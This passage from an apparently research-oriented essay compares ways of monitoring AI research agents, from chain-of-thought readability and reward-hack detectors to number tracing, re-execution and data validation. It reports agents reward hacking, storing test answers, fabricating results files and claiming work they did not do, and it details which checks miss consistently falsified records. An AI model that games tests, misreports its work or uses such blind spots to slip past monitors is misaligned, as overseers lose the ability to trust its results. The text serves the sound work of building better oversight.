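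Legibility and coverage scores can differ widely. Suppose a question in English asks for the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. A complete derivation in German scores 0 for legibility, because the reader may not know German, but 4 for coverage. The sentence "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" scores 4 for legibility but only 2 for coverage, because it doesn't explain where the 25 came from. Similarly, if a research agent writes "I'll report run 14", the monitor can easily understand the sentence but can't tell whether the agent chose that run because of its test score.

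To check the scoring, Emmons and colleagues damaged good chains of thought. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language lowered the legibility score, and deleting steps lowered the coverage score. They then scored five reasoning models' chains of thought on difficult science, mathematics and abstract-puzzle questions. Average legibility ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% of the maximum, and average coverage from 95.3% to 99.4%.

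These high scores cover only correct answers. Emmons and colleagues left out incorrect ones because a confused model may write confused reasoning for reasons unrelated to monitoring, but a monitor of research has to read confused reasoning too. The scores also reflect what a model writes by default, not what it would write if it were trying to conceal something.

Emmons and colleagues chose a human reader as the standard and expect other monitors, such as advanced AI, to understand at least as much, but a weak monitor may understand less. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models available at the time, assigned the scores, and the researchers acknowledge that the scorer's ability affects which steps it expects to see in writing. A small trusted model might need steps that both a person and Gemini 2.5 Pro could fill in. A developer could test this by having the monitor read the agent's reasoning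 and reconstruct the agent's decisions.

Models' reasoning may become less readable with further training. Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding only correct answers in training could let a model's reasoning drift away from ordinary language. Training a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable could also make the text a less accurate guide to how the model reached its decisions. OpenAI's 2025 evaluations found no material decline over two large training runs, but did not rule one out at a larger scale.

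OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The findings come largely from adversarial evaluations, and Astra was less likely overall to violate safety and security restrictions in OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

A change in model design could make models even harder to monitor. Fortune (2026) reported that several AI safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, which run information through the same layers repeatedly. Looping weakens the argument from necessity because it lets a model take more steps before it has to write anything down. The experts feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all, but they did not claim that it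 had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

### Evidence from the machine

If the reasoning is missing or uninformative, the rest of the transcript may not be enough for a monitor. Zheng and colleagues gave a language model the task description, the agent's trajectory and the recorded outcome of benchmark runs, and asked it whether the agent had engaged in reward hacking. Its accuracy averaged 36.4% over three trials. By majority vote, it missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the clean runs.

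The test was small. Judging by these percentages, it appears to have used 40 hacks and 40 clean runs from only 26 tasks. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the trajectory alone doesn't contain enough information for reliable detection. But missing information would normally lower a monitor's score to about 50% on a balanced sample, not below it. The model seems to have misread the evidence it had, perhaps by treating unusual but permitted actions as cheating.

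The result is also far worse than those of the RH-Detect monitors, which likewise had only transcripts. One possible reason is that many RH-Detect hacks are obvious from the text. The people who labelled the BenchShield runs could see how the developers had set up the machine. They could also check the grader's source code to see which of the agent's actions could affect the score, and the record of how the grader had scored the run to see whether they had. The model had only the agent's side of the run and the final result.

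BenchShield adds some of the missing evidence by recording which files the agent could read or change, what it submitted, which files the grader used and where the final score came from. A deterministic check compares these events with rules for the task, such as a ban on reading the hidden answers. When an event needs interpretation, BenchShield sends the relevant evidence to language models acting as specialized auditors.

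Zheng and colleagues tested the system on 144 runs.

| Type of run | Runs | Judged to be cheating | Cleared | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, no loophole available | 34 | 0 | 34 | 0 |
| Honest, loophole available | 50 | 3 | 37 | 10 |
| Agent exploited a loophole | 60 | 50 | 2 | 8 |

If undecided runs count as unflagged, BenchShield had a detection rate of 83% and a false-alarm rate of about 4%. The reported accuracy of 96% leaves out the 18 undecided runs. If those count as errors, accuracy falls to 84%.

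Zheng and colleagues compare the 96% with the 36% that the model achieved from trajectories alone. The gap probably overstates how much the machine's records help, because the two tests used different samples and only BenchShield could decline to answer. In addition, the 34 runs without a loophole only executed the benchmark's reference solutions, and BenchShield cleared all of them. A fairer test would give the same monitor the same runs with and without the machine's records.

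A monitor that reads only the opening steps and the final answer would miss most of the hacking that Zheng and colleagues identified in public benchmark runs. Agents usually did legitimate work first. The median first attempt at a hack came 60% of the way through the run, and the median first success came at 76%.

The deterministic part of BenchShield takes less than two minutes per run and needs no language model. With the auditors, checking a run costs about $5 to $10, which could be a lot for a developer checking thousands of experiments. The method also requires control of the machine, so someone who receives only a finished paper and its code cannot use it.

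A monitor that reads records of file access can still miss a false result. In one task, an agent had to extract mathematics problems from documents, write a program to grade answers, run a specified small model on the problems and report its accuracy. The agent instead built the results file from the correct answers. It was allowed to read those answers and write the results file, so it broke no access rules. An auditor found the fabrication by comparing the submitted files and their edit history with the purpose of the task.

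## Repeated readings, excerpts and comparison

A developer who has given a monitor every available record can still change how the monitor reads them. The monitor can read a trajectory several times, compare it with others, work from excerpts or choose which files to open. *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* (Kale, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested monitors on agents that misbehaved covertly. It found that the right scaffolding could let weaker models reliably monitor stronger agents, and that human reviewers helped most when they saw only the cases a monitor had already flagged. But most forms of scaffolding need extra compute, and many raise the false-alarm rate.

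### Reading the same program eight times

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, a November 2026 preprint by independent researcher Dong, measured what a monitor gains from repeated readings. The preprint also covers scientific code, results and data, but its most detailed tests of scaffolding used ordinary programs.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was given a specification and some visible tests for each of 540 problems, and wrote a short Python function for each problem in each of two rounds. Dong then ran a larger set of hidden tests. Programs that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones counted as defective, and those that passed both counted as correct. This produced 110 defective programs and 910 correct ones, from which Dong drew 150 at random.

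The monitor, GPT-5.6 Terra, came from a different company, OpenAI. It read the specification, the visible tests and the program, and listed any faults it found. Dong counted a program as flagged if the monitor rated at least one fault serious enough to block the program.

This design tests scaffolding rather than a weak monitor's ability to check a strong agent, because a small model wrote the programs and the monitor was newer and probably at least as capable. The programs were also far simpler than a research project, with a typical reference solution of six lines. However, every defective program had passed the visible tests, so its fault was probably harder to find than an average bug.

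A single reading flagged 10.7% of the defective programs on average. When Dong counted a program as flagged if any of eight readings flagged it, the detection rate was 30.0% (95% interval 20.0% to 40.7%) and the false-alarm rate was 16.0%. From one reading to eight, detection rose by 1.68 percentage points for each percentage point increase in false alarms, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 4.5% for a single reading.

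If 1,000 programs passed their visible tests and had the same share of defects as Dong's full set, about 108 would be defective. One reading would correctly flag about 12 programs and wrongly flag about 40, while eight readings would correctly flag about 32 and wrongly flag about 143. The seven extra readings would add about five false alarms for each additional defect they catch.

Some of these alarms may be justified, because even the hidden tests do not cover everything. Dong repeated the eight readings on the correct programs, and the monitor flagged 20 of the 150. Two of the 20 gave a different output from the reference solution on an input the monitor had mentioned. Nine matched the reference on every input the monitor mentioned, and for the other nine, Dong could not get a testable input from the monitor's comments.

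### Why eight readings catch only 30%

If the readings were independent and every defect were equally easy to find, eight readings would catch far more. One reading misses a defect with probability 1 − 0.107 = 0.893, so the chance that at least one of eight catches it would be

1 − 0.893^8 ≈ 0.60.

The actual detection rate was half that, so a defect missed in one reading must have been more likely than average to be missed in the next.

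This pattern can arise just because some defects are harder to notice than others. Suppose the monitor can notice only 30% of the defects, and has a 36% chance of noticing each of those every time it reads them. One reading then catches 0.30 × 0.36 = 10.8% of all defects, and eight readings catch 0.30 × (1 − 0.64^8) = 29%. Both figures are close to what Dong measured.

The true pattern must be more complicated, because the eighth reading still added 1.9 points, more than it would in this example. Some defects probably have a small chance of detection at each reading. A defect that the monitor detects 2% of the time has an 85% chance of being missed in all eight readings, so eight readings aren't enough to distinguish defects the monitor can't detect from those it rarely detects.

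The monitor also tended to raise false alarms on the same correct programs repeatedly. If its eight readings had been independent, each with a 4.5% false alarm rate, it would have flagged about 31% of the correct programs at least once, nearly twice the actual share.

A developer could try to reduce false alarms by requiring at least two readings to flag a program. In this test, that would have removed about half of the correct detections. Of the 33 defective programs the monitor flagged, 17 were flagged in only one of the eight readings. The stricter rule would have caught the other 16, or 15% of the 110 defective programs, which is not much better than a single reading.

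Repeated reading also doesn't help if the verdict never changes. Dong's system ran some models at temperature 0, which makes a model's output nearly the same each time. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at this setting as a monitor and gained only 1.8 points between one reading and eight. The design can't separate the effect of the setting from that of the model.

The monitor can flag a defective program without finding the defect. It flags some correct programs, so it will also flag some defective ones for the wrong reason, and more readings give it more chances to do so. Dong kept the monitor's explanations from one reading, in which it flagged nine of the 110 defective programs. It described the actual failure in only five to seven of these, as judged by two models that often disagreed. No person rated anything in the preprint, and an AI agent ran the studies under Dong's direction.

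### An extra instruction and a pool of models

Dong also tried adding one sentence to the monitor's instructions, telling it to find what the visible tests do not cover. In a single reading, the monitor flagged 25 of 56 defective programs, up from 10 without the sentence. It also flagged seven more of the 56 correct programs than before, although the 95% interval for that change includes zero. Dong then tested the sentence with eight readings on the full set of programs.

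In a separate test, Dong pooled 20 readings by three models and counted a program as flagged if any of them flagged it. Eight readings came from GPT-5.6 Terra, eight from Claude Haiku 4.5 and four from GPT-6 Astra.

| Scaffolding | Readings | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 1 | 10.7% | about 4.5% |
| Repeated reading | 8 | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Repeated reading by three models | 20 | 48.2% | 36.0% |
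| Repeated reading with the extra sentence | 8 | 60.9% | 36.7% |

Pooling should help when models miss different defects, and it caught some that GPT-5.6 Terra had missed. But it also combined the models' false alarms. The extra sentence caught more defects than the pool at almost the same false-alarm rate, with fewer than half as many readings. The 95% intervals for the two detection rates overlap (49% to 73% with the sentence and 37% to 60% for the pool), so the advantage may be smaller than it looks. Rewriting the instructions costs little, so a developer could try it before paying for more models.

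However, the sentence suited this test unusually well. Every defect was designed to lie outside what the visible tests covered, so the instruction directed the monitor to the right place. A developer who doesn't know what kind of flaw an agent has introduced can't give such a precise hint. The wording also matters. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the monitor and four readings, the same sentence raised detection by 20.9 points and false alarms by 8.0, while another instruction, about how to grade faults, had no clear effect.

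More flags did not clearly lead to better programs either. After one round of revision, the share of programs that passed the hidden tests was 5.4 percentage points higher with the extra sentence than without it. The 95% interval runs from −0.9 to 12.1 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

Fifty-seven of the defective programs went unflagged in all 20 pooled readings. Two models reviewed these cases and agreed that in 44 of them, the specification didn't determine what the program should have done on the failing input. A research monitor has the same difficulty if nobody has said whether time-outs count as wrong answers.

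Dong tested whether a clearer specification would help. For 32 of the programs, a model added a rule to the specification, and the monitor read the same code again. The monitor correctly described the failure in nine cases, compared with none under the original wording and none when Dong added other text of the same length. In the other 23 cases, the added rule contradicted the hidden tests and so misled the monitor. The evidence is weak because all nine successes came from five problems, but it suggests that a developer may sometimes gain more by stating the requirements fully than by having the monitor read the code more times.

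### Comparing trajectories in groups

A monitor can read many trajectories together instead of reading one trajectory many times. Suppose an agent evaluates ten models on the same 1,000 questions, and one of the ten scoring scripts divides by 920. A monitor that sees all ten scripts can notice that one differs without knowing the correct denominator, which it would need to know if it saw only that script.

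Deshpande and colleagues tested group comparison on TRACE. They showed each monitor one, five or ten trajectories at a time, told it to look for outliers and asked for a verdict on each. They also varied the share of clean trajectories in the group from 25% to 90%. GPT-5.2's macro F1 rose by 18 points to 63% when it saw trajectories in groups. Claude Opus 4.5, which flagged single trajectories least often, improved by 34 points in groups of ten.

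The paper measures the effects of group size and composition mainly by the match rate, which is how often a monitor describes a hack correctly. Most of the improvement came from showing monitors five trajectories instead of one, and increasing the number to ten added less. All the models did better when more of the trajectories in the group were clean. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the match rates for single trajectories conflict. The paper gives 61% for GPT-5.2 in one place and a range of 35% to 41% for all models in another.

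Macro F1 doesn't count false alarms separately, so it is also unclear how many the comparison caused. Part of the gain may come from the instructions, which suited groups better than single trajectories.

The groups gave the monitor another advantage. A group of ten that is 90% clean contains one hack, so a monitor biased toward finding an outlier is right that there is one. In ordinary use, many groups might contain no manipulated experiment, and the same bias could cause a false alarm in each of them.

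Comparison can also fail when most of the trajectories share a flaw, which can happen because agents built on the same model tend to behave alike. For example, Agent Laboratory tends to choose the first four benchmarks on the list, so a monitor comparing its runs might treat that choice as normal and flag the few runs that chose differently. Match rates were lower in groups with more hacks, which is consistent with this concern.

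Length also limits how many trajectories a monitor can compare. Deshpande and colleagues stopped at ten because several of the models could read at most 200,000 tokens at once. Research trajectories are longer, so fewer would fit, although a developer could save space by comparing only the scoring scripts or the final logs.

### Working from excerpts

A developer can also give the monitor less to read. In extract-then-judge monitoring, one model reads the whole transcript, notes the task and quotes the passages that seem most suspicious. The monitor then scores the transcript from those notes and quotations alone. Quan and colleagues tested this on 800 RH-Detect outputs. The table gives the AUROC for each arrangement.

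| What the monitor read | Qwen 3.5 Flash as monitor | GPT-5 Nano as monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.977 | 0.816 |
| Excerpts it had picked itself | 0.958 | 0.788 |
| Excerpts picked by GPT-5 Nano | 0.879 | 0.788 |

Neither monitor did better with excerpts than with the full transcript, although GPT-5 Nano's drop was small enough to be chance. Qwen 3.5 Flash did worst when GPT-5 Nano, the weaker model, picked its excerpts. It ranked about 12% of the pairs of hacked and clean outputs in the wrong order, compared with 4% when it picked its own and 2% with the full transcript.

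Excerpts save money mainly by having a cheap model do the long reading and an expensive one do the judging. If the cheap model leaves out the relevant passage, the expensive one can't recover it. For example, to expose the missing time-outs, the cheap model would have to quote both the log line with 1,000 attempts and the much later line with 920 scores. Neither line looks suspicious by itself, so the cheap model has to understand the flaw before it can choose the right evidence.

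Using a stronger judge still helped. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 0.879 when it judged excerpts extracted by GPT-5 Nano, while GPT-5 Nano scored only 0.816 when it read the full transcripts. A developer may therefore benefit from a strong model even if it can read only short excerpts. However, the test may understate the harm done by poor extraction, because the judge received the full text whenever the extractor's output was empty or invalid.

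RH-Detect is also an unfavourable test of excerpts in one respect, because the sample left out MALT and every transcript over 28,000 tokens. Excerpts should be most useful when a transcript is too long for a monitor to read well. Quan and colleagues cite earlier research in which extract-then-judge monitoring could outperform reading full trajectories. Their own results are AUROCs, which don't show how much of the loss came from missed hacks and how much from false alarms.

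### Letting the monitor choose its evidence

A monitor with access to the files can search them for evidence instead of relying on excerpts picked beforehand. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of judge on recordings of people doing office, design and other computer tasks. A "direct" judge received the whole sequence of screenshots and actions at once. An "agentic" judge used software tools to open the action log and whichever screenshots it selected.

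The judge had to decide whether a recording fulfilled an instruction. To create failures, the researchers had annotators write pairs of similar instructions and record both tasks, then swapped the recordings. In one example, the instruction asked for a logo with a triangle, but the recording showed someone drawing a pentagon, then colouring and exporting it as requested. The later steps looked fine, and good execution can similarly hide a poor choice at the start of an experiment.

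The table gives results on the harder part of the benchmark (301 failures and 227 successes) for five of the eight models that the researchers tested both ways. Here the detection rate is the share of failures that the judge rejected, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successes that it did not accept. Missing or invalid answers count as errors in both groups.

| Judge | Detection rate, direct | False-alarm rate, direct | Detection rate, agentic | False-alarm rate, agentic |
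|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.7% | 43.6% | 90.0% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 30.0% | 89.7% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47.2% | 14.1% | 71.1% | 32.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 61.5% | 6.2% | 65.4% | 24.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57.1% | 37.0% | 31.9% | 38.3% |

Of the eight models, only GPT-5.5 improved on both measures when it chose its own evidence, and its balanced accuracy rose from 68.6% to 80.9%. Qwen 3.6 27B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, caught slightly more failures but raised four times as many false alarms, so its balanced accuracy fell from 77.6% to 70.4%. GPT-5.4 mini caught far more failures but also raised more than twice as many false alarms, so it had mostly become more likely to flag any experiment.

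Some of the weaker judges looked at very little of each recording. Half of the recordings had 121 steps or more, each with a screenshot. GPT-5.5 opened about 12 screenshots per recording on average, while Gemma 4 31B opened about one, the minimum its instructions asked for. But Gemini 3.1 Pro opened about 30 and its balanced accuracy barely changed, so opening more screenshots is not enough to improve accuracy.

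The harder recordings may exaggerate Qwen's loss because the researchers picked ones that three other freely downloadable models, working as agentic judges, often got wrong. If Qwen 3.6 27B made similar mistakes in that role, the selection would have put it at a disadvantage there. On the easier recordings, its balanced accuracy fell by only 2.4 points, from 96.0% to 93.6%, while GPT-5.5's rose from 84.4% to 92.6%.

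The software that connects the model to its tools also had a large effect on accuracy. With the same instructions and recordings, Qwen 3.6 27B had a balanced accuracy of 71.6% in OpenAI's Codex, 70.4% in OpenCode and 51.2% in OpenHands. A poor result for a weak monitor with tools may therefore partly reflect the software. Lù and colleagues changed the whole setup when they moved from direct to agentic judging, so they could not tell how much of any gain or loss came from the choice of evidence.

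## Tools that run, trace and recompute

Lù and colleagues gave their judges tools that only fetched evidence, which the judges then had to interpret. Tools can also do some of the judging. A weak monitor may be unable to judge whether an accuracy of 76.1% is plausible, but it can run the scoring script and compare the result with the accuracy reported in the paper. Each tool checks only one thing, so developers need to know which faults it misses.

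### One accuracy figure and four checks

Suppose again that a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and 220 incorrectly, and times out on the other 80. Under the researcher's instructions, time-outs count as wrong. The agent's script saves the answers, scores them, prints the score in a log and writes 0.700 to a results file. The agent then reports 70.0% in its paper.

Number tracing compares the paper with the results file and the results file with the log. Re-execution runs the agent's code again on the same inputs. A trusted recount scores the saved answers with code that the agent did not write. Data validation tests the data, here for questions that appear in both the training and test sets. The table shows which checks would catch each of six faults.

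| Fault | Figure in the paper | Number tracing | Re-execution | Trusted recount | Data validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent mistyped the figure | 77.0% | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The agent reported the baseline's score as the new model's | 72.0% | Only if it checks which run the score came from | Yes | Yes | No |
| The agent wrote a false score in the log, results file and paper | 75.0% | No | Yes | Yes | No |
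| The script left out the time-outs | 76.1% | No | No | Yes | No |
| Test questions got into the training data | 70.0% | No | No | No | Yes |
| The agent barely tuned the baseline | 70.0% | No | No | No | No |

If the agent also falsified the saved answers, recomputing the score from them would give the same false result, and the monitor would have to rerun the model to detect this.

### Why a consistent falsehood passes

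Dong tested number tracing and re-execution on small scientific results. Dong started with 74 programs that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written for SciCode, a benchmark that divides research problems into steps with numerical tests written by scientists. All 74 passed their tests. Dong packaged each program with its inputs, a run log, a results file that cited lines in the log, and a short report that named the source of every number.

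Each package had a clean version and a faulty one. In 49 of the faulty packages the records disagreed, for example because a sign had flipped or the report had two digits in the wrong order. In the other 25, Dong wrote the same wrong value in the log, the results file and the report, so the records agreed with one another but not with the code.

| Check | Inconsistent packages flagged (of 49) | Consistently wrong packages flagged (of 25) | Clean packages flagged (of 74) |
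|---|---|---|---|
| Number tracing | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, four readings | 49, after seeing the tracing results | 23 | 12 |

Number tracing missed all 25 because it checks only whether the number in the paper matches the results file and whether the results file matches the log. It never uses the value that the code actually produces. In one case the correct value was 1 but all three records gave 1,000, so both checks passed. A more precise comparison would not help, because none of the three records contains the correct value.

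GPT-5.6 Terra found most of these errors by working out the answer from the code and inputs. It gave a sound explanation for 21 of the 23 packages and miscalculated for the other two. The results were single numbers or lists of at most ten items, so this is little evidence that a monitor could do the same for a training run. As in Dong's tests on ordinary programs, the monitor was probably not the weaker model.

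Re-execution caught 70 of the 74 faulty packages, including most of the consistently wrong ones. The four it missed had values close to zero. The comparison used the default settings of NumPy, a Python numerical library, which ignore differences of up to about 10⁻⁸ when numbers are that small. If the true value is 10⁻¹² and the report gives 10⁻⁹, the report is wrong by a factor of 1,000 but still passes. A deterministic check therefore depends on someone choosing a suitable tolerance.

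Dong read all 12 of Terra's flags on clean packages and found that eight identified real defects in how the packages had been put together, such as a report that named the wrong source for a program's inputs. The other four came from errors by the monitor. Counting all 12 as false alarms would have blamed the monitor for eight flags that were caused by the evaluation designer's mistakes.

Re-execution has a similar limit to number tracing. It tests whether the code produces the reported results, but not whether the code computes the right thing. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) points out that generated code can run successfully and still implement the wrong algorithm. A log that the agent cannot edit, like BenchShield's, would make it harder to falsify all the records at once, but would not reveal that the algorithm is wrong.

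### Real numbers from the wrong run

Unlike Dong's reports, papers by research agents often do not name the source of every number. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had nine agents each write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed an integrity check by GPT-6 Astra, often because the agent claimed work it had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

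In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) traced individual numbers from these papers. They labelled 256 numbers by hand, set aside those that were settings rather than results, and found that 53 of the remaining 211 had no proper support. In 47 of the 53 cases, the value existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. One paper reported a standard deviation as an average error. In another, the only match for a reported multiplier of 1.57 was a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

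Searching the files for a reported value is therefore a poor check. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a deterministic checker that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the words that label it in the files:

score = shared words / (√(all distinct words in either) × √(words around the claim)).

If the claim and the label each have four words and share three, they have five distinct words between them, and the score is 3 / (√5 × √4) = 0.67. The checker requires a score of at least 0.12. It also repeats the scoring with up to ten slightly different values, such as 0.4581 and 0.4585 for a claim of 0.4583, and certifies the claim only if the claimed value scores higher than all of them. This guards against coincidental matches in files with many similar numbers.

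In one paper, the checker certified an entropy of 0.8749 because the matching entry was labeled as the same quantity. It did not certify a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the agent's files, because the best match was a configuration setting. The researchers also had Claude Opus 5.5 judge each claim using the three best-matching entries.

| Method | Supported claims accepted (of 158) | Unsupported claims accepted (of 53) |
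|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 158 | 50 |
| Deterministic checker | 78 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 150 | 19 |

Even one of the strongest current models accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. The checker accepted far fewer, but it also failed to certify half of the supported ones. Of the 126 claims it left uncertified, 80 were supported, so a monitor that treated every uncertified one as false would be wrong about most of them. The two methods work better together. Of 129 claims that the researchers had not used for tuning, 52 were accepted by both methods, and 51 of those had proper support.

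A program can also check more numbers than a model is likely to. The benchmark's judge rated papers by Claude Opus 5.5 almost as highly as those by GPT-5.6 Sol, but the checker certified 14% of Opus's numbers and 63% of Sol's. The judge had two or three traceability criteria per paper, so it may have examined only the headline results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis because they did not label enough of Opus's numbers to test it.

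### Validating the data

The data can be wrong even when the code and the report are both correct. To test this, Dong drew 280 samples of 120 rows each from four physical-science data sets and supplied a description of each column, including its unit. Half of the samples were clean. Each of the others contained one of seven faults, with 20 samples per fault.

A deterministic validator, written from the column descriptions before Dong built the samples, flagged 92 of the 140 faulty samples and none of the clean ones. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 65 faulty samples and four clean ones in four readings. Together they flagged 112 faulty samples (80%), because each was better than the other at catching certain kinds of fault.

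The validator caught every sample with duplicated rows, impossible negative values, wrongly rounded numbers or a placeholder of −999 for missing data. These samples account for 80 of its 92 detections. It did badly on swapped columns and mixed-up units, unless the change pushed a value outside the permitted range or broke another simple rule. Terra flagged 20 of the samples that the validator missed, and correctly described the fault in 18 of them. In one, it flagged an average radius of 1.6 picometres as impossible for three atoms whose radii spanned a range of 135 picometres. Dong had converted the average to a different unit.

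Neither method caught any of the 20 samples in which Dong shuffled the outcomes among 30% of the rows. Each row still looked plausible, and the error appeared only in how the columns related across many rows. Terra also missed all 20 samples with duplicated rows, though a short program finds such rows every time. A developer would do better to have a language model read the column descriptions and write such a program than to have it look for duplicates itself.

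The cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 was unusable on this task. It flagged 67 of the 140 clean samples, and for at least 48 of those 67 it made a claim that was false for the file, such as giving the wrong row count or reporting a column missing when it was present. A program can give the correct count to a monitor that miscounts rows, but Dong did not test whether this would have helped Haiku.

### Held-out tests and language-model judges

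If an agent has trained on the test file or stored its answers, rerunning the code and tracing the reported numbers will both confirm the inflated score. A developer can expose this with held-out tests, which the agent has never seen.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared held-out tests with language-model judges on 154 difficult programming problems. The agents were OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, all running 2025 models. They could read and edit the visible tests, but the researchers held out 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. A solution counted as suspicious if it passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one.

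This rule picked out 14 solutions. Seven were reward hacks, three were partial solutions that relied on shortcuts, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or overlooked an unusual case. The rule also missed some cheating. In a few runs, Claude Code stored the answers to some of the visible tests but still failed others, so those solutions never met the first condition. Three of Claude Code's shortcut solutions passed every test, including the hidden ones, because the tests did not cover the cases where the shortcuts fail.

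The judges read only the problem and the agent's final code. Nine of the 154 problems had faulty or overly strict tests, which made it unclear what counted as cheating. On the other 145, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no known errors on the work of Codex and Claude Code, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, missed four hacks, which were probably all there were, judging by the published percentages. Four cases are too few to rank the better judges. Gabor and colleagues did not review every solution that all the methods had cleared, so they may have missed some hacks.

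They concluded that held-out tests added little to a good judge. But they warn that cheating is probably much easier to see in a short contest program than in a large code base, and that other researchers have had less success with judges. Held-out tests need few resources to run, so a developer with many solutions to check could use them as a first filter. In a research project, though, someone has to collect the extra test data and keep it from the agent, and an experiment on a new question may have no known answers to test against.

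### Checking code without running it

When there are no tests to run, the monitor has to judge the code by reading it. Dong's third study used 81 SciCode programs that failed the scientists' tests and 150 that passed. The monitors read each program eight times without seeing any tests. At first, the instructions presented the whole research problem as the task, even though each program covered only one step. Dong then kept the programs the same but rewrote the instructions to name that step's function as the task, with the wider problem as background.

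| Monitor | Task in the instructions | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Whole problem | 87.7% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Single step | 72.8% | 36.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Whole problem | 40.7% | 27.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Single step | 25.9% | 18.0% |

Under the first instructions, some of Terra's false alarms were complaints that a program for one step did not solve the whole problem. The new, clearer instructions lowered its false-alarm rate by 32.7 percentage points, but also lowered its detection rate by 14.8 points. If 100 of 1,000 programs were defective, Terra would correctly flag about 88 and wrongly flag about 618 under the first instructions, compared with about 73 and 324 under the second. The new instructions would reduce the share of flags that are wrong, but most would still be wrong.

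Some of the labels may be wrong too. Dong cites an expert audit of SciCode that found that some tests reject correct solutions. A test relies on the judgment of the person who wrote it instead of the monitor's, so it can repeat that person's mistakes.

A monitor can also compare the code with the paper. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) tested 22 models on finding 92 real mismatches between published papers and their code, mostly in AI. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 46.7%. GPT-5 Mini slightly outperformed the larger GPT-5, partly because it listed more possible mismatches per paper.

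The models did best when the code lacked a step the paper described, and worst when the paper left out an important step in the code. A monitor can check the code for each step the paper describes, but to catch an omission from the paper it has to identify which of many unmentioned details matter. A line of code that drops time-outs without the paper mentioning it is an example of this harder case. False alarms were less of a problem for the stronger models. On 20 papers the researchers examined closely, 88% of GPT-5's flags and 95% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's were correct, but the two models found only 51% and 41% of the known mismatches.

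In *scicode-lint*, Samsonau (2026) tried to make up for a weak monitor's lack of expertise by having two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, help write 66 narrow checks for it. Each check comes with an explanation of the flaw and a list of innocent patterns to ignore. One check, for example, is for code that computes an average from the test data before splitting off the test set. Qwen3-8B, a small model that runs on a single graphics card, then applied all 66 checks to a file in one to two and a half minutes.

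The small model was 97.7% accurate on short examples written for the checks, but did less well on real code. In human-labelled data-analysis scripts, it caught every case of that kind of leakage, and 65% of its flags were correct. It caught only 18% of cases where the programmer had used the same test set repeatedly, and none where training and test data overlapped. In code from published papers not used to refine the checks, Sonnet judged 54% of the model's flags correct, but only 11% of those about training AI models. Expert questions can therefore help a weak monitor catch some flaws, but the hardest category, training AI models, was also the closest to a research agent's work.

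Samsonau notes that conventional program analysis is currently more reliable for flaws that a fixed rule can describe. In *Back to Basics*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) found that adding hints from program analysis to transcripts improved the performance of six weak monitors.

### Whether the baseline was fair

A program can expose an under-tuned baseline by counting the settings an agent tried for each method, but equal counts do not guarantee a fair comparison. The agent might have searched sensible learning rates for its own method and useless ones for the baseline, or chosen a baseline that nobody uses any more.

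*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of research-agent systems, recommends that papers state where a baseline's code came from, how much tuning it received and what the agent changed. These facts would help, but a person or a capable monitor would still have to decide what a reasonable researcher would have done. They would also have to judge whether a benchmark is too easy, a metric is unsuitable or a conclusion goes beyond the results. Many projects don't release enough material for even the mechanical checks. Of the 24 systems in the survey, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released random seeds or execution records.

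### The cost of running it again

Re-running an experiment can take as much time and computing power as the original run. In Into the Unknown, the agents took 1,943 hours to produce 135 submissions, or about 14 hours each, and the judge took 63 hours to assess them, or about 28 minutes each. The agents spent some of their time reading and writing, but repeating the experiments would still have taken far longer than reading the results. It could also have required a lot of hardware, since six of the 15 problems came with eight high-end graphics cards each.

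A developer can save most of this by re-running only the quick steps. Rescoring saved answers takes minutes even if producing them took days, and would expose the missing time-outs. The developer can also repeat a few experiments chosen at random. If an agent invented two of 20 results, repeating five gives a 45% chance of including at least one invented result (1 − (15 × 14) / (20 × 19)), and repeating ten gives a 76% chance. The agent must not know in advance which ones the developer will repeat.

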